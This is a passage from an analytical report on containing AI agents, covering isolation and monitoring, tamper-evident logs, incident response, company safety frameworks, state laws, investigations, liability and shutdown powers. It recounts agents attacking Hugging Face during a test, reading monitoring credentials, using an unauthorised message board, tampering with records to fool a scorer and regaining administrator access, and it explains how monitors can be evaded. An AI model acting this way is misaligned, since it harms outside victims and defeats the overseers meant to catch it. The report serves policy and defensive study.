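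Isolation can also hide an agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Many companies install security software on every computer to look for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's corporate customers found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of events afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. An agent with a harmful aim could use the unobserved time to look for weaknesses.

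A monitor inside the virtual machine would again let the shop see what the agent does there, but the agent could reach the monitor. A monitor outside is safer but records only what crosses the boundary. The shop could use both and send each record to another machine as soon as it's made. CoSAI recommends logs that reveal tampering. In one such design, each record contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous record, so anyone who alters an entry must also alter every later one to hide the change. The shop can detect even that if it regularly publishes the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't change it. The log can still be wrong from the start if the agent interferes with the monitor before the monitor records anything.

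## What containment requires inside an AI company

Every boundary around an AI system works only while people maintain it, notice when it fails and have the authority to act. A log that reveals tampering, for example, is useless if nobody reads it. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work either continued or restarted within days.

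### The jobs that somebody has to do

Suppose a monitor at the online shop raises an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Saturday because the coding agent is sending data to an unfamiliar address. Whether the alarm helps depends on decisions the shop made long before.

Someone has to be responsible for keeping the monitor running, testing it and answering for gaps in its coverage. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the July tests, which is the kind of gap that person should find. Responsibility can also lapse when a company reorganises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a disputed case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, the company should be able to name the person now responsible for each of the team's duties.

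The company's alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. If it goes to a junior employee, that employee needs permission to cut the agent off without first asking a manager, and needs to know that a false alarm won't count against them.

Restarting an agent should be a separate decision from stopping it, preferably made by a different person. Suspicion is reason enough to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop loses the company only a few hours' work. To restart it safely, the company needs to know what happened and why it won't happen again, and colleagues waiting for the agent may press the employee who stopped it to restart it.

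Employees who disagree with a decision need a way to object without risking their jobs. OpenAI announced one in September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and that those who lose an argument over whether to disclose it can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal helps if a middle manager is blocking disclosure, but much less if senior leaders are. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed staff to report breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Anonymity protects the objector better, though it makes it harder to ask them follow-up questions.

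OpenAI also set a deadline of six business days for telling the public about cases that are ready to disclose, and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations, like the attack on Hugging Face, will generally take longer. The deadlines should still speed up disclosure of smaller incidents. OpenAI disclosed six such incidents that day, the earliest of which had happened the previous October.

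### OpenAI's new rules, applied to May, June and July

After the attack, OpenAI began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate systems or approve a restart. The most severe alerts now page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

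The escalation rule would probably have made the biggest difference. OpenAI's list of behaviours that may call for escalation includes unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, and an internal team had seen signs of both in late May. Under such a rule, safety and security leaders should have learned of the problem about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But someone would still have had to recognise the behaviour and judge how serious it was, and in August OpenAI was still developing its severity levels.

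The 30-minute rule would have mattered most on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A security tool had detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network, and responders correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using an unauthorised message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test need not stop. Since the alert was plainly not false, the new rule would have pointed to a pause. Under the rule, somebody also has to justify continuing a test, rather than justify stopping it.

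Staff could still make the same decision they made in June. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the scanning might have been rated lower. Responders might also dismiss an alert as false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack things. OpenAI has not explained the June decision, but dismissing the alert for that reason would have been an easy mistake. IANS advises companies to set thresholds in advance for when scanning, unauthorised access or the use of credentials becomes an incident, which would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

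In July, OpenAI restarted testing two days after opening a security incident. The responders in June had identified the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. If restarting had required a separate decision, the person making it might have brought together what the two groups knew, but only if they asked what the agents had been doing as well as whether engineers had fixed the flaw. OpenAI's protocol will determine who approves a restart, but its August account does not specify what evidence that person must see.

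None of the new rules would clearly have helped after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were the intruders.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly about the early signs. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that these signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for 27 June.

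### Stopping and restarting

To stop every copy of a model, a company has to know which copies are running. Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it took days to stop them everywhere. It reported that all work involving the main model's family had shut down by 23 July, then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's remedy, a central system of the same name that tracks models across its research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. This is a large improvement on the response in September, when an escaped agent ran for more than two hours after the alarm.

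If the system works as described, people account for nearly all the remaining delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, about an hour in total. Jeff Brown, a security specialist at IANS, calculated that the July agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt them. If future agents worked ten times as fast, they would need less than 80 minutes, leaving staff little time to spare.

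OpenAI is therefore working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. This would interrupt harmless research more often, because nobody could dismiss a false alarm first.

Stopping a model quickly has limited value if the company restarts it too easily. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* discusses a separate case in which OpenAI restored limited internal access to models that can work for long periods. OpenAI had tested new safeguards and found that they caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only ones of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. These results were reasonable evidence only about models running with those safeguards. A day later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents had been running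 without the protections it gives its products.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Incident rules apply once something has gone wrong. Companies decide which models need stronger safeguards beforehand, under published policies called safety frameworks.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, which now centres on a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

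Flexibility has some merit, because nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would matter most. A Risk Report can also cover a danger that nobody had set a threshold for. But outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has kept a promise to pause, and much less easily whether it has used good judgement.

The policies compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. OpenAI's is the oldest, but when it published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

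| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to stronger safeguards | The company's assessment in its Risk Reports, which cover sabotage by its own models | A "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability | A "critical capability level", with misalignment grouped with the ability to do AI research |
| Internal use | Covered by the sabotage assessment | Covered, including development at the Critical level | Covered for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research ability |
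| Who decides | The company, with some powers for an independent trust | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| Room to relax the rules | Some commitments depend on competitors | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections | Much depends on the company's judgement |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly tie safeguards to a model's abilities rather than to evidence about its aims. This suits containment because a company can measure abilities more directly than aims, but it matters which abilities trigger the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but notes that only cyber ability triggers safeguards against them. The commentary also objects that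 OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework commits the company to little.

Google DeepMind's main check is a safety case, a documented argument that the company has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended safety case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research ability. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must currently approve the safety case before any broad deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but considers its governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

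Anthropic gives outsiders a somewhat larger role. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has been able since April 2026 to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trust can therefore get a second opinion even if management doesn't want one, though a review does not itself give the trust the power to stop a training run.

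The July attack exposed a gap that most of these rules would leave open. The main model was not intended for release and was being tested to find out how dangerous it was. Safeguards that start only after a company finds a dangerous ability cannot protect anyone during the test that finds it.

Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models in the attack may already have crossed the level at which OpenAI's own policy called for pausing development. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber ability. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI should have decided the same about the earlier models, because the company measures its own models and decides what the results mean.

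OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes a requirement that would close part of the gap. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration for now, and it is still working on the framework that would turn these guidelines into rules.

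Competition gives each company a reason to relax its rules. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's new clause about rivals to commercial pressure to release models quickly. A company that holds back while a less careful rival goes ahead may lose business without making the world much safer. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

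### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably have doubted that better rules could prevent such accidents for long. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to work out what is happening.

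Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but the operators had a control panel light that suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water when the reactor needed more. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make such accidents more likely by adding parts that might interact. He also thought that complex systems need people on the spot with the authority to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and strict procedures, and he doubted that an organisation could have both.

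From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with remarkably few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that authority could shift. A carrier ran on strict rank most of the time, but when things got busy, whoever knew most made the decisions, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger could halt landings. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist working on the same ideas, described a seaman who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a commendation the next day.

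Neither theory is easy to test. A plant that has run safely for 30 years may be reliable, or it may just not have had its accident yet. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He found enough alarming near misses to side mostly with Perrow, even though no weapon had ever gone off by accident. He also found that the organisations involved had reasons to play down their mistakes, so they learned less from them than they could have.

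AI development fits Perrow's idea of complexity well. At OpenAI, agents used a service for distributing software as a message board and then as a way onto the internet. The company's security tools became part of the problem too, since Axios reports that the 956 stored secrets the agents could read included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring software. Agents may be worse in this respect than anything Perrow studied, because they can deliberately look for faults to combine.

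Coupling is looser in an AI company than in a nuclear reactor. A reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, whereas a paused model does nothing. OpenAI lost only time and money when it paused training for two weeks. But pausing doesn't undo what agents have already done. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Coupling also tightens as a company relies on agents for more of its research, because each pause interrupts more work.

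AI companies meet few of the conditions that seem to make carriers reliable. A carrier's crew lands the same types of aircraft thousands of times, while an AI company tests new models whose abilities it doesn't yet know. The people on call in June had security expertise, but interpreting what they saw also required knowledge of how models behave. OpenAI now recognises that such incidents can need both. Companies can adopt some of the carriers' practices before the technology stabilises, such as holding drills for staff who receive alerts and thanking people who stop a run because of a false alarm.

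Perrow seems closer to the truth about whether unexpected failures will happen. But a company can stop a model without much danger, so it has a better chance than a reactor's operators of keeping a failure small. This makes the company's willingness to stop the model especially important.

### Who pays for a delay

The company that decides whether a delay is necessary also pays for it. Suppose a pause would cost a company £40 million and would prevent an accident that might otherwise cost the company £1 billion and everyone else £9 billion. The company should pause if the chance of the accident is above 4% when counting only its own losses, or above 0.4% when counting everyone's. If the chance is between 0.4% and 4%, continuing is in the company's financial interest but not the public's.

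Nobody knows the true chance of an accident, which makes the conflict worse. Managers who want to carry on can settle on a low estimate without being dishonest, especially if stopping would mean losing a product launch now and another manager would have to deal with any accident later.

The usual reply is that accidents harm AI companies too. The Hugging Face attack interrupted OpenAI's training and delayed the release of Astra, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. OpenAI also took on a lasting expense for new monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

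These costs clearly changed OpenAI's behaviour, so the reply is partly right. But most of the changes came after another company had suffered the damage. The incentive is also weakest for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. An accident that does £500 billion of harm costs a £50 billion company no more than one that does £50 billion. A company also has little financial reason to prevent harm that nobody will trace back to it.

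Making the company pay for more of the harm would narrow the gap. In the example of the £40 million pause, a company that had to cover half of other people's losses would stand to lose £5.5 billion, so pausing would be worthwhile for it at any chance above about 0.7%.

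## What containment requires from law and public bodies

A company has little reason to cover other people's losses unless the law requires it to. It also can't credibly audit its own safeguards or investigate its own accidents, and it can't hold its rivals to the same rules. By late 2026, governments had made the most progress on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. They had done much less to settle who investigates an accident, who pays for it and who can order a dangerous system to be stopped.

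### Standards and outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The first is the company's own controls, which monitor a model's abilities and alignment and should keep it from hacking other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

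The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

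The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding and its text allows that laws may eventually follow. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Auditors should test the boundaries around a model as well as its behaviour. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that monitor models' alignment so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could read this as an instruction to study only the model's behaviour. To judge containment, the auditor should log in with the agent's credentials and check what they give access to. These checks should cover training and testing environments as well as products, because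 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in which the company had left its main safeguards off.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but it is a good question because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one. Financial auditing had the same weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred auditors from selling those companies many other services. The accord includes no similar board or restrictions.

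Congress could require outside assessment. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center notes that a federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would require an assessment by an independent third party, whereas European rules rely on a manufacturer's own declaration. But the proposal is still a discussion draft.

### What developers have to report

The European Union, California and New York have moved beyond voluntary promises to legal requirements for AI developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks, despite a political shift against regulation. Illinois has passed a similar law.

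The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Companies that sign must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported that month, but those are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

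California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's copy).

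New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to match California's law more closely. The final version still has a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and lets a new state office write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

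| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Loss of control | A risk that companies must always assess | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Use inside the company | Little cover for models that never reach the market | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Risk summaries every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
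| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |

The American laws would not have required companies to report most of the incidents of 2026. A company must report loss of control that hurts someone, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the malicious code that one of Anthropic's models published, which ran on 15 real systems, did harm on that scale.

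Another reporting category might have covered the Hugging Face attack. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands and tampered with records. But they did this mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The company also makes the first judgment about whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of opinion.

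California deliberately narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill included limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but the state loses most of its warnings. If one escape in 200 injures somebody, a state that receives reports only of injuries will miss about 199 escapes for each one it learns of. In aviation, by contrast, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976 to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

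A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face either. The time limits start when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it has happened. OpenAI disclosed its role one day after its staff worked out what had happened, which would satisfy any of the three deadlines. The harmful delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. A reporting rule can also give companies a reason to monitor poorly, since a company that detects less has less to report. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to monitor their most capable agents and report how much of those agents' activity they monitor.

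SB 53's supporters value it partly as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. They defend the law's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims, but say California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the original law, now wants a stronger one too.

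These state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls costly and inconsistent. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Meanwhile, California's legislators have introduced bills on independent oversight of developers and on AI that improves itself.

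### Finding out what went wrong

To be useful, an investigation must explain why an incident happened, not just report it to the government. METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped examine the Hugging Face attack, wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* notes that METR had already documented 44 cases, across several large developers, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

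METR mainly wants to know what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally the company would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

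Its own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this. The investigators had six days on site, and the company set the scope. They learned a great deal about what the agents did and wrote, but OpenAI itself traced some of the cheating to a particular training run. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the company's account of the cause, which is what matters most for preventing another attack.

Air accident investigators can act without the airline's permission. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter and inspect an accident site, take the flight recorders, and subpoena documents and testimony. It decides what to investigate and publishes its conclusions even if the airline objects. The board uses the manufacturer's engineers because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation.

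The board's purpose is to prevent future accidents, and other bodies decide who was to blame. American law supports this separation by keeping the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The same separation would suit AI companies, whose staff may be more candid about an alarm they ignored if their words won't become evidence against their employer. Injured people could still sue, using facts gathered in other ways.

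People investigating AI incidents would need some powers that plane crash investigators need less, because an ordinary repair can erase digital evidence, while wreckage is hard to hide. OpenAI accidentally erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt an internal service in early July. A law could require companies to preserve the logs, the training records and a copy of the model as soon as they suspect a serious incident. It could also let investigators work on the company's premises, so that the model's weights would not have to leave a secure system.

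The comparison is weaker on expertise, because the people best able to interpret a new model's behaviour mostly work for the company that made it or for its competitors. A public investigator would have to pay well and borrow specialists, and would still sometimes fail to find a cause. But an investigator with legal powers could at least establish which safeguards were running and who knew what, without a theory of the model's motives.

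### Who pays for the damage

Kapoor and Narayanan want more investment in controlling agents. They also think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. For example, if an online shop's coding agent broke into another business, the victim should be able to recover its losses without proving that a person ordered the attack.

Under ordinary negligence law, the victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Someone is careless if they leave out a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the chance of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

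B < P × L

Suppose a company could have monitored a test for £100,000, and a break-in would cost its victim £20 million. If the chance of a break-in was 2%, the expected loss was £400,000, and skipping the monitoring was careless. If the chance was 0.2%, the expected loss was £40,000, and skipping it was reasonable. The outcome of a lawsuit could therefore depend on a probability that nobody can measure well, and the company would hold most of the relevant evidence.

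A court may reject the defence that none of the company's competitors monitored such tests. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm, Hand's court held the owner responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tug owners did. Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Published safety frameworks and incident reports should make it easier to show what a careful AI company would have done.

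A simpler rule is strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove carelessness. Courts already apply a similar rule to employers, who generally have to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employee disobeyed instructions. Strict liability for AI agents would remove the argument about P and give the company a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

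Strict liability would still leave hard questions. The victim has to know whose agent did the damage, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI told it. If the developer trained the agent badly and the shop gave it far too much access, a court would have to divide the cost between them. One sensible principle is that each pays for what it could control, but a small shop may lack both the money to pay and the expertise to judge a model's risks.

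The largest accidents could bankrupt the developer and leave victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance would help. The United States, for example, requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed their coverage. Insurers might also insist on better containment before selling a policy, although they have few past AI accidents on which to base a price.

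Legislators have mostly avoided liability rules so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability to transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. The RAISE Act, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, allows the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it gives injured people no new right to sue. A $1 million penalty gives little reason to pause to a company that expects to lose £40 million by doing so.

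### Ordering a shutdown

Suppose AI agents are attacking hospitals and their developer refuses to stop them or cannot find every copy. Someone in government would need the authority to order a shutdown, and in most countries it is unclear who that would be.

*3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. The department relied on export controls, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Those rules govern who may receive a technology, so they are an awkward way to stop a model that is doing damage from its developer's own data centre, possibly before anyone outside the company has used it.

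The government might instead ask a court for an injunction, or the president might invoke emergency economic powers. Legislators did not write these powers with runaway software in mind, and the company could dispute them while the agents kept working. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model. But withdrawing a model from the market does not necessarily stop the company from running it internally.

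California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The final law does not include this duty. Neither California's emergency office nor New York's new office can order an emergency shutdown under these laws.

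An order would also have to arrive in time. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access in less than 13 hours, so a report that arrived after 72 hours would have been useful mainly for the investigation. The company will nearly always have to act first. The government's power matters when the company can't or won't act, and officials need to agree beforehand on whom to call and what evidence they require.

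A good emergency law would name the official who can order an AI system taken offline, let that official act on reasonable suspicion, and make the order lapse after a few days unless a court extended it. The short limit would protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, since three days offline would be expensive but would rarely put a company out of business. The same law could require cloud providers to cut off a named customer, which would help if the developer had lost control of its own systems.

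If copies of an AI system are running in several countries, a government's ability to shut them down depends on who controls the machines. An American company can switch off its own servers in Ireland as easily as those in Ohio. An American shutdown order would have less effect on a foreign customer running its own copy, and none on the owner of a hacked server abroad who doesn't know about the model. More than 70 countries belong to a cybercrime treaty that requires each to keep a contact point available at all hours. Governments could use the same network for AI emergencies, but China and Russia have not joined the treaty.

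No government can recall weights that are already public. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey an order to delete it. A hundred people still have copies, and any of them can make more. Officials could still ask hosting sites to remove the files and cloud providers to refuse to run them, which would make the model harder to use on a large scale. The remaining protection is to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. An emergency power is therefore most useful before release, while the developer still holds every copy.

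### Slowing down together

Kapoor and Narayanan interpret a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier" as reflecting a concern that safety work is not keeping up with AI's abilities. Scribner reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in AI ability.

Scribner compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. A penalty for cheating can change this. Suppose a company would gain G by secretly continuing, inspectors would catch it with probability q, and the penalty is F. Holding back is then the better choice when q × F is greater than G. If a company stands to gain £1 billion and has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty would need to be above £5 billion to make cheating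 a losing choice. Better inspection would raise q, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

Rival companies can't easily agree among themselves to restrict what they produce, because competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. American courts generally don't treat similar statements or actions by rivals as enough to prove an illegal agreement. The risk of a lawsuit could still make companies' lawyers nervous about sharing even a description of a dangerous flaw.

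Regulators could ease that worry by publishing guidance on what safety information rivals may share. For a slowdown, a law that sets the same limits for everyone would be safer than a private agreement, because it would be open to public debate and would bind companies that did not want to join.

A national law generally does not bind developers abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and their use.

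Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre, because it needs a lot of power and cooling, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips inside are calculating. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and a country might not let foreign inspectors look closely enough to tell which they are doing.

A limit on computing power would also become weaker over time. If a dangerous model now takes ten times the permitted computing power, and better methods halve the amount needed every year, a developer could build one within the limit in a little over three years. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, which would be even harder to inspect. They would also need to agree on how to respond to violations, since no international court could collect a £5 billion fine from a major power.

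The politics were unfavourable in 2026. At a summit in India in February, the US delegation spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July, 29 countries agreed to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in China, without the United States. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) adds that the United States and China both joined a G20 statement on new technology in September. The statement supported innovation and workforce development, which falls far short of an agreement to inspect each other's data centres. Sharing warnings about escaped agents may be a more realistic start, because neither government wants them in its networks and neither would have to slow its AI development.

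### The case against heavy intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against far-reaching government action in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are most wary of measures that restrict people before anyone has shown harm, burden people not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

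Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The basic methods are widely known, and the best publicly available models are only months behind the leading private ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license each release and restrict the publication of model weights, which would give it lasting power over what people can build and publish.

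Some would rather put effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Schools, hospitals and power grids need help finding and fixing their security flaws whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped agent. Resilience does not depend on a single barrier, so it would still help if someone found a cheaper way to train a powerful model.

This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI out of the hands of criminals, the essay's main subject, but a weaker one against rules for containment. When a developer's own agents attack another company, the developer is most directly responsible, and a rule requiring it to monitor those agents does not punish anyone for a stranger's crime. The harm is also no longer hypothetical. Kapoor and Narayanan's position leaves room for such rules. They regard standards for how AI companies govern themselves as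 a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development, and in their essay on resilience they complain that Washington has not acted even on widely supported ideas such as audits and transparency.

Resilience takes time to build. A hospital may take months to replace an insecure system, while a developer that already owns a monitor can turn it on in an afternoon. The two measures can be used together, with the monitor protecting the hospital until it replaces the system.

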